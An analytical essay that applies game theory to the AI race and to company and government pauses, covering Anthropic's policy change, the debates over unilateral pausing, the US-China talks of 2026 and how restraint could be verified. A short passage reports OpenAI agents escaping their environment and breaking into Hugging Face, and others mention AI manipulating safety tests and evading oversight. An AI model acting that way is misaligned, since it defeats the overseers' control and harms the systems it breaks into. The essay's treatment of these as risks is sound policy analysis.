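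The gap between *r* and *c* may also shrink as the race goes on. One critic of version 3.0 objected that caution isn't a permanent trait, and that a developer that moves as fast as an incautious rival can hardly call itself cautious. Leaving *b* aside, if keeping up raises *c* from 10 to 25 percent in the example, the benefit of staying falls from 6 percentage points to 1.5.

The best evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals comes from their policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since 2023. This makes it more likely that *b* is positive. But a company can copy a framework without reducing its risk much, and some of the eleven might have written one without Anthropic's example.

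*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can lower the industry's overall risk through a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. This mechanism is plausible, though the evidence is one chief executive's experience of his own strategy. Amodei also concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field. That acceleration increases the pressure on rivals, so it belongs in *a*, on the other side of the inequality.

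Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish part of this comparison if the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that others create anyway. It must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If that argument is a major part of the justification, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. This disclosure is useful, but Anthropic still writes the comparison itself.

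### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it without relying on the prisoner's dilemma, which he said is a very poor fit for the current situation. He had already rejected the view that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. One part of the interview is titled "The AGI race isn't a coordination failure".

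Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. This is in tension with the policy's own explanation, which describes a collective action problem. Such a problem normally requires everyone to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Companies that would exploit a rival's pause could still have that preference, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But if they would race even when offered mutual restraint, and prefer mutual racing, they are playing a deadlock. No conditional promise from Anthropic could then change their minds, and only something that altered their payoffs, such as regulation, would help.

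He argued for the change mainly by pointing to incentives inside the company. The old policy had worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable, as when it pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The next targets, such as protecting models from the most capable state-backed thieves, might have required a pause of several years. That prospect gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, which made it harder to assess the risk honestly.

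Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. He expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He thought a company would have more credibility proposing a draw when it was winning. He thought pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doubted that anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a good commitment. He regarded the promises in Appendix A as a signal of intentions, not a robust solution to the coordination problem.

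Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it would not honor, and they already considered a pause unlikely. They value the new reports for covering models used only inside the company and explaining why Anthropic decided to proceed. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should be pushing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

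Some harsher critics said that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as tying the company to the mast, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot. But the critics have a point, because in Schelling's analysis a promise influences others when breaking it would hurt the person who made it. A company that can rewrite its policy at any time loses only some trust by doing so, and Anthropic evidently judged that losing this trust would do less harm than keeping the commitment.

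Critics also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stand to become very rich if the company stays at the frontier, so they profit from the conclusion that safety requires it to stay there. That doesn't make the conclusion false, since the values of *w*, *r* and *c* don't depend on who benefits, but it is a reason to want someone else to measure them. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, all five keep racing even though at least four are wrong.

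## Would a pause by one company lead the others to pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted every major developer to take part, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't act quickly. The labs kept training. A common objection was that rivals would carry on even if one developer stopped. One version, in the forum thread *AI pause will likely backfire*, is that a halt by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances, does little about the wider race and favours the least responsible developers.

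That reply does not fully address what the letter asked for, which was a mutual pause. The blogger Scott Alexander made fun of this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together and an opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead. But unless a government orders a mutual pause, some company must stop first or promise to stop.

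### Four strategies

A company that thinks the race is too fast has roughly four options, and each makes sense only if its rivals are of a certain kind:

| Strategy | What it assumes about rivals |
|---|---|
| Stop, whatever others do | They would rather hold back too once they trust the company to stay stopped, or they race more safely without it |
| Pause for a limited time, and resume if nobody follows | Some would follow within that time, and the company can make up most of the ground it loses |
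| Promise to pause if others do | They believe the promise, and each side can tell when the other has met the condition |
| Wait for regulation | They would obey a law that they wouldn't match voluntarily, and the law arrives in time |

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on GovAI's website, describes a scheme in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities and resume only after reaching safety thresholds. It has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. They could share an auditor and all pause if any one model fails its tests, or the law could require them to run tests and pause. The shared auditor is the most interesting version for game theory, because every developer would learn of a failed test and wouldn't have to guess whether its rivals had a reason to stop.

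### What the companies offered in 2026

In June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. Anthropic did not offer to go first. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that the company warned unilateral slowdowns could backfire if less cautious developers kept going.

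In the summer's best-known accident, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped its intended environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the essay "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios quoted the passage in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

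In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He specified that "pacing" did not mean halting training. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong, but by September 2026 he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

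Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other labs, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Leaders at Google and xAI also agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Many sceptics of unilateral action would not have predicted that a rival would promise to match one company's commitment so quickly. But the commitment was to let outside evaluators watch, which doesn't slow a company down much, so Altman's quick response is weak evidence about whether he would have matched a halt.

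Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Anthropic and OpenAI saw their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. That is closer to a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting even when sure the other will cooperate. If assurance is all the two companies lack, there is more hope of a pause than the label suggests.

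Some employees of frontier AI companies have asked for the means of providing assurance. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a letter in which 1,224 of them asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They left open when anyone should use those tools.

By November Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, along with the six-week delay mentioned earlier.

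How much time do such measures buy? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate their effects:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
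| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week delay to a training run postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thought this figure was slightly too low, and all of the estimates are very uncertain. They still suggest that the length of an announced pause is a poor guide to how much a company has given up.

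### Alexander against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argued against the first strategy in the table, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). He defined it as the view that safety-minded companies must stop whether or not the race continues without them, that their safety-minded employees should quit, and that safety-minded countries should restrict AI even if others don't, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

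Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. If that fails, he wants Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as possible, pause together just short of superintelligence, and "burn the lead" on safety research. They would release their system at the last moment before a less careful rival could beat them. Waiting that long to pause would let them use very advanced AI for the research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but can't think of a better one for a world that doesn't manage a global pause in time. He objects that SURA gives up this fallback for a tiny improvement, if any, in the chances of Plan A.

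Three days later, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had picked the weakest form of unilateral pause and admitted as much deep in his post. In Irving's version, a leading company stops work on new capabilities and moves the staff to safety research and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training. It can define the pause to suit the way its own teams work, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and can adapt the definition later if others join.

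Irving also denied that persuading a company to promise a conditional pause is strictly easier than persuading it to pause. The promise requires no pause until rivals act, but it commits the company to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Anthropic's Appendix A, with its conditions about what every relevant competitor can demonstrate, is a fair example of a commitment that depends on this kind of evidence. The chance of error is also higher when two companies must each judge the other. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of recognising that the other has met its condition, both recognise it only 64 percent of the time.

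This seems right, but Irving's limited pause runs into the same difficulty at the end, when someone at the company must decide whether the others have followed. A rival might postpone a training run by six weeks but carry on with the rest of its research, and people could disagree about whether that counts as a pause. The advantage of Irving's plan is that the company is already holding back while it argues about this, whereas under a conditional promise everyone is still racing.

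Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that a fallback matters because a global pause may well not happen, and considered this Alexander's strongest point. He disagreed with Alexander about the trade-off. He thought extreme forms of SURA might damage Plan C but expected, without being sure, that reasonable forms would help both plans on balance.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that Plan C differs little in practice from openly nationalistic calls to win the race. Both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first. He prefers rules that would still work well if everybody followed them, and considers Plan C the opposite of such a rule.

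Alexander replied that he had never ruled out bargaining. His first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among safety-minded companies. But he would no more ask one company to pause alone than ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers a different comparison. Drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second group.

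The analogies differ on whether the careful company is resisting a danger or adding to it, which depends on the quantities in the exit calculation above. Alexander's analogies also don't fit Irving's proposal very well, because the proposal is less like surrendering than like holding fire for a week to see whether the enemy will do the same.

### How much must a visible pause prove?

In the stag hunt introduced earlier, the payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Company B will hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that company A will too. If B starts out 30 percent sure, A's pause must raise B's confidence by more than 20 percentage points to change B's best choice. If the payoff for holding back alone is −3 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 80 percent and the required increase to more than 50 points.

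Whether it does depends on who else might have paused. B has to consider two possibilities: A will keep holding back as long as B does, or A will start again as soon as it suits A. Say a company of the first kind would announce such a pause 70 percent of the time, and one of the second kind 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, B's confidence after seeing the pause is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3} = 50\%,$$

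which is exactly the lower threshold. To reach 80 percent, an uncommitted company would have to make the same announcement no more than 7.5 percent of the time. In other words, the pause must be about 2.3 times as likely to come from a committed company as from an uncommitted one in the first case, and about 9.3 times in the second.

A pause that sacrifices little is a weak signal, because an uncommitted company could make it too. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's six-week delay was such a pause. OpenAI probably gave up more with its partial pause, but it had already lost control of its own agents, and even a company determined to win might have stopped then to fix the problem. A company that halted all its capability research without an accident to explain the halt would send a much more convincing signal.

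It would also lose more if nobody followed, and here the limited pause has a real advantage. Let both companies be racing, for a payoff of 1 each, and count a situation that lasts for a tenth of the race as worth a tenth of its payoff. If A pauses for that long and B ignores it, A gets 0.9 and has lost 0.1. If B joins at once and both hold back from then on, A gets 3 and has gained 2. With *p* as the chance that B joins, the attempt is worthwhile when

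$$2p > 0.1(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.048.$$

The same calculation for the other cases gives these minimum chances:

| | Holding back alone is worth 0 | Holding back alone is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause for a tenth of the race, then resume** | 5% | 17% |
| **Stop for good** | 33% | 67% |

So a company that gave its rivals only a one-in-five chance of following should reject SURA and could still accept Irving's proposal.

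A limited pause by A can lead B to pause even in a prisoner's dilemma, which is what the game becomes if the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4. If A has stopped for good, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by joining the pause, so B races. If A will resume after a tenth of the race unless B joins, B gets only 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 by racing and still gets 3 by joining, so joining is better. For this to work, B must believe that A will resume if B keeps racing and will stay paused if B joins.

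The arithmetic assumes that A can return to the race where it left off, which favors Irving's argument. If AI is speeding up AI research, a month lost early could set A back by far more than a month, and A could lose its chance at a prize that goes to whoever finishes first during the trial. The top row of the table would then be closer to the bottom row.

### A developer outside the agreement

Now add company C, which will never pause. While A or B is racing, C stays behind. If both pause, C catches up with probability *z*, and A and B get 0 instead of 3. Mutual restraint is then worth 3(1 − *z*) to each of them, and in the original stag hunt the confidence each needs in the other rises to

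$$q > \frac{1}{2 - 3z}.$$

If C has no chance of catching up, the confidence A and B need in each other is the familiar 50 percent. It rises to 71 percent if C's chance, *z*, is 20 percent, and to 91 percent if *z* is 30 percent. Once *z* passes one third, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, although neither has become greedier or less trusting. A visible pause by A could then make B completely confident in A without persuading B to join.

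Plan C is designed to address this problem. Alexander proposes that the leaders pause only for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company, perhaps six months or perhaps two, which keeps *z* low. The leaders would have to know how long their lead was and pause close to a threshold that nobody has located.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argued that if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and the industry would end up taking more risks. The 2013 race model partly supports him. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a pause that shrinks the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the risk from 70 to 90 percent. But the model leaves out safety research, which is the purpose of the pause. A pause would reduce the risk overall if the research lowered it by more than the lost lead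 raised it.

For American companies, C may be Chinese. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as thinking the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and agrees. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. This is Irving's limited pause applied to countries instead of companies, and it aims to persuade C. If C can be persuaded, *z* depends partly on the pause and should not be taken as fixed.

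### Would an agreement be legal, and whom would it favour?

The simplest way for A and B to gain confidence in each other is to sign an agreement, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging", and according to Constantin he wants an American antitrust waiver. A company that pauses on its own needs no waiver, which is another point in favour of Irving's plan. A legal duty to pause also avoids the problem. Conditional promises are the hardest to reconcile with competition law, because the companies would want to discuss the conditions with each other, which the law discourages.

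Antitrust law treats a joint pause with suspicion for good reason. Customers would wait longer for better AI, and a few large companies would have an excuse to coordinate on other things. These are reasons to keep any waiver narrow, with public terms and official supervision. They are weak reasons to reject a slowdown altogether, since a government that considered the danger serious could grant such a waiver.

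The objection from self-interest is harder to settle. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in second place might take this to mean that it would stay second. If a freeze is worth 3 to the leader and 1.5 to the runner-up, and racing while the other pauses is worth 2 to either, the leader sincerely wants the agreement but the runner-up would still break it.

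Self-interest also gives companies reasons not to pause. Martin noted that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. A leading company in that position has a lot to lose by announcing that it will slow down. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering and accepted that the change of focus would have a downside.

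How a company treats rules that would bind it is a better test of its sincerity. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, responded to the September appeals by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, as Axios reported. Waiting for regulation makes sense only if a company isn't also trying to prevent it. Such lobbying also makes a voluntary pause less persuasive, because rivals that know about it have more reason to think the pause will end as soon as it becomes expensive.

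## How have governments used the race argument, and do the facts fit it?

Companies that ask governments to slow everyone down often hear that a slowdown would help China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September 2026, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for restraint. Axios quoted him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. In June, he had called that prospect America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

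Bessent's first remark amounts to saying that the best reply to racing is to race. That holds in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a deadlock, so it doesn't show which game he had in mind. His use of "because" suggests a stag hunt, since in the other two games the United States would race even if China paused, and China's intentions would be irrelevant.

His second remark is about how bad it would be to lose. In the stag hunt described at the start, mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2 and mutual racing 1. If holding back alone is worth −98, restraint makes sense only for a country that is at least 99 percent sure its rival will hold back too. In practice that is close to a prisoner's dilemma, except that very good inspections could still make restraint worthwhile.

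### What officials have said

American officials had treated AI as a race well before Bessent's remark. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says the United States and its allies must win. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, treats the same competition as a danger because it may lead developers to spend less on managing risks.

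| Statement | Argument | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, 2024 | The United States should race to AGI | Shared structure only, and incomplete, since it leaves out how China would respond |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Winning is imperative, so the government should remove obstacles | Shared structure only |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Competition can squeeze safety | Shared structure with the 2013 race model |
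| Bessent, 2026 | No pause, because the rival won't pause | Shared structure with several two-player games |

None of the three American statements mentions a game or a model, and the documented uses of them come mostly from critics. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the 2013 race model and RAND's prisoner's dilemma report, and uses the unilateralist's curse by name. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore largely the critics' reconstruction of what officials believe.

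The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model of the race. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome enforceable rules that bind both sides, because it would rather both held back than both raced. A government that expects to win might prefer that both race, which would make the game a deadlock. Trump may also have doubted that anyone could enforce global rules, so his remark doesn't establish which game the United States is in. But if the American position is a deadlock, better inspections won't change that preference, and the argument should be about whether the United States is right to prefer a race.

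### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, three times in 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, the new Board of Trade seemed to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. By 16 September, eight days after Bessent said the United States couldn't pause, the Trump administration was open to discussing shared risks with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

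The Washington summit later that month produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

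Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

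These agreements show that the two governments can cooperate on some AI issues. But they are a weak test of whether either would slow down, because a country could use an incident channel and compare testing methods while racing as fast as it could. The talks could still show each side how dangerous the other thinks AI is.

Xi's call for coordination may reflect a preference for mutual restraint, but a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour rules, since they may hold back the leader more. China has called for coordination for some time, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A better test of its motives would be whether it accepted limits, with inspections, that bound its own developers as tightly as their rivals.

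### Does each state act as one player?

Two-country models give each state one set of payoffs and one decision, which didn't fit American policy in 2026 well. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that around the friendly May summit, the State and Treasury departments sanctioned Chinese firms, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were engaged in "industrial-scale" theft of advanced AI from American companies.

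The US has both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by conditionally allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China. They take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently tried to race. The US later imposed new curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described as a test of the détente. One of these, a rule on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

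A country can have a single strategy and still adopt mixed policies. The United States could sell chips to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, and impose sanctions to bargain harder. Disagreement between groups within the United States is better evidence that it has no single strategy. State lawmakers were restricting data centres at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), while federal officials wanted to build faster.

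AI companies have their own interest in the race argument. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would damage America's prospects against China. Rendall and colleagues compare lobbying by the technology industry with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

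This matters for the model because a government may depend on those companies for its estimate of the payoffs. Suppose racing alone is really worth 2 to the country and mutual restraint is worth 3, as in a stag hunt. If the companies persuade the government that racing alone is worth 4, it will believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even when it is certain its rival won't.

A state made up of many actors also finds it harder to keep a promise. For the United States to "hold back", as it can in a model, officials in Washington must get several private companies to comply, and the next administration must keep the policy. China's government has more direct power over its companies, but it would also have to know what they were training.

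### Is China racing to AGI?

Whether the facts fit the race argument depends partly on what counts as racing. *Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if its policy on frontier AI is driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI before its competitors. By this definition, a country can spend heavily on AI and compete hard for customers and military power without racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote that paper, argued in July 2025 that no AGI race was under way. Their reasons were that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models had public weights. They also cited an analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the public evidence about its investment showed a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026,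 also thought China did not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

China's published plans support this view. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, with adoption targets of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government could meet those targets with models somewhat behind the frontier.

Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, talked openly about building superintelligence. If companies are trying to reach AGI while the state mainly wants useful applications, there is no single answer to whether China is racing to AGI, and officials in Washington can find evidence for whichever answer they expect.

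The evidence against a race also has gaps. Moonshot's release of a near-frontier model's weights in July 2026 is consistent with either racing or not racing. Publishing weights seems a poor way to win because anyone can copy them, but a company that is behind might do it to attract developers and reduce its rivals' revenue while it tries to catch up. A secret national project would leave little trace in speeches or budgets, though it would still need chips and electricity that spies and satellites could look for.

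China may also be concentrating on applications because it lacks the chips to do anything else. If so, its current policy is weak evidence of what it would do with more chips. The public evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that China's government has not visibly organised a race to AGI, but it gives much less support to the prediction that China would stay out of one.

Even the narrow claim is a problem for Bessent's argument. If China isn't racing to AGI, it might match an American slowdown, and "the Chinese won't pause" simply assumes that it wouldn't. An official who believed the game was a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't need that assumption, but would have to argue that the United States should race even if China held back.

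### Would the winner dominate everyone else?

Much of the case for racing depends on the idea that the first country to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* questions how large that lead would have to be. If AI develops through a series of capability levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

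How far ahead a six-month lead puts a country depends on how fast AI is progressing. If a new level arrives every two months, the country is three levels ahead. If AI has sped up its own development so much that a level takes 12 days, the country is about 15 levels ahead. The dispute over decisive advantage is therefore largely about whether progress will speed up that much and whether the trailing country will stay six months behind.

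Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a laggard might catch up. Progress at the frontier may become increasingly hard, while followers can learn from the leader's models. A rival might also steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would stop the most capable state attackers. Kratsios's accusation therefore weakens part of the case for racing, because if China can steal American models on an industrial scale, an American lead is less likely to become a monopoly.

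A leader would also need time to manufacture weapons in large numbers. James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues reply that states might still be quick to strike in a crisis if they *feared* losing their deterrent.

An extremely fast acceleration could produce a large lead, but it would also make it harder for anyone to keep control of the AI. A government that loses control of its system has no strategic advantage, however far ahead the system is. These arguments don't rule out a decisive advantage, and the paper calls them inconclusive, but they do undermine the claim that even a small lead would be enough for one.

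*Against racing to AGI* summarises its case by changing the payoffs in two steps:

| | Race alone (T) | Mutual restraint (R) | Mutual racing (P) | Hold back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race counted | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With less chance of a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The paper concludes from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking this is right, because a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so with these payoffs a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. The change therefore achieves less than the paper suggests.

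A further small change, setting the value of racing alone at 2.5, would make more difference. Restraint would then be the better choice for a country more than 67 percent sure that its rival would also hold back. There is good reason for this change, because the paper subtracts the dangers of racing only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. The paper notes that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance but leaves this out of the table, and including it would strengthen the argument.

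### Could anyone verify restraint?

If each country would hold back only if it were sure the other would too, inspection matters a lot. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a pact can work between countries that will never trust each other. In Wagman's view, they need to agree only on when to slow down and on which dangers neither wants, such as AI that evades oversight or helps someone make biological weapons, even if they disagree about privacy, censorship or how fast AI should progress.

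Wagman's brakes depend on early warning signs, which could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified steps before reaching that capability.

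Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". A calculation, which is not in the article, shows how the two work together. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a country that keeps the pact gets 3 and one that cheats secretly gets 4. Let *d* be the chance that the other side detects the cheating in time. The pact then collapses and both countries race, for a payoff of 1 each. Keeping the pact is better when

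$$3 > 4(1-d) + d, \quad \text{that is, when } d > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If secret racing is worth 10, because the prize is close to a decisive advantage, the required chance of detection rises to 78 percent. A penalty worth 5, such as severe sanctions, brings it back down to 50 percent. So inspectors don't need to catch every violation, but the more a country believes it can gain by cheating, the more likely they must be to catch it.

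Detection "in time" may be the hardest part. Inspectors can look for large data centres and their electricity use from outside, but only someone inside a company can tell how much of its research is done by AI. Wagman concedes that independent evaluators inside American companies wouldn't by themselves reassure Beijing. Rendall and colleagues add that states may refuse the monitoring a treaty would need, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification could therefore work for some years and then fail, which would still be useful if safety researchers used those years well.

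Some cooperation needs no verification. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States stood to benefit if Soviet weapons were harder to misuse, whether or not the Soviets reciprocated. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share solutions for keeping AI under control. The promise to keep humans in military decisions is less self-enforcing, because a country may see an advantage in automating its own decisions, and a rival would find it hard to check from outside how much say a human operator had.

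### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They argued that talk of a race could encourage haste and make cooperation harder even if nobody was racing yet, and that it could help start a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

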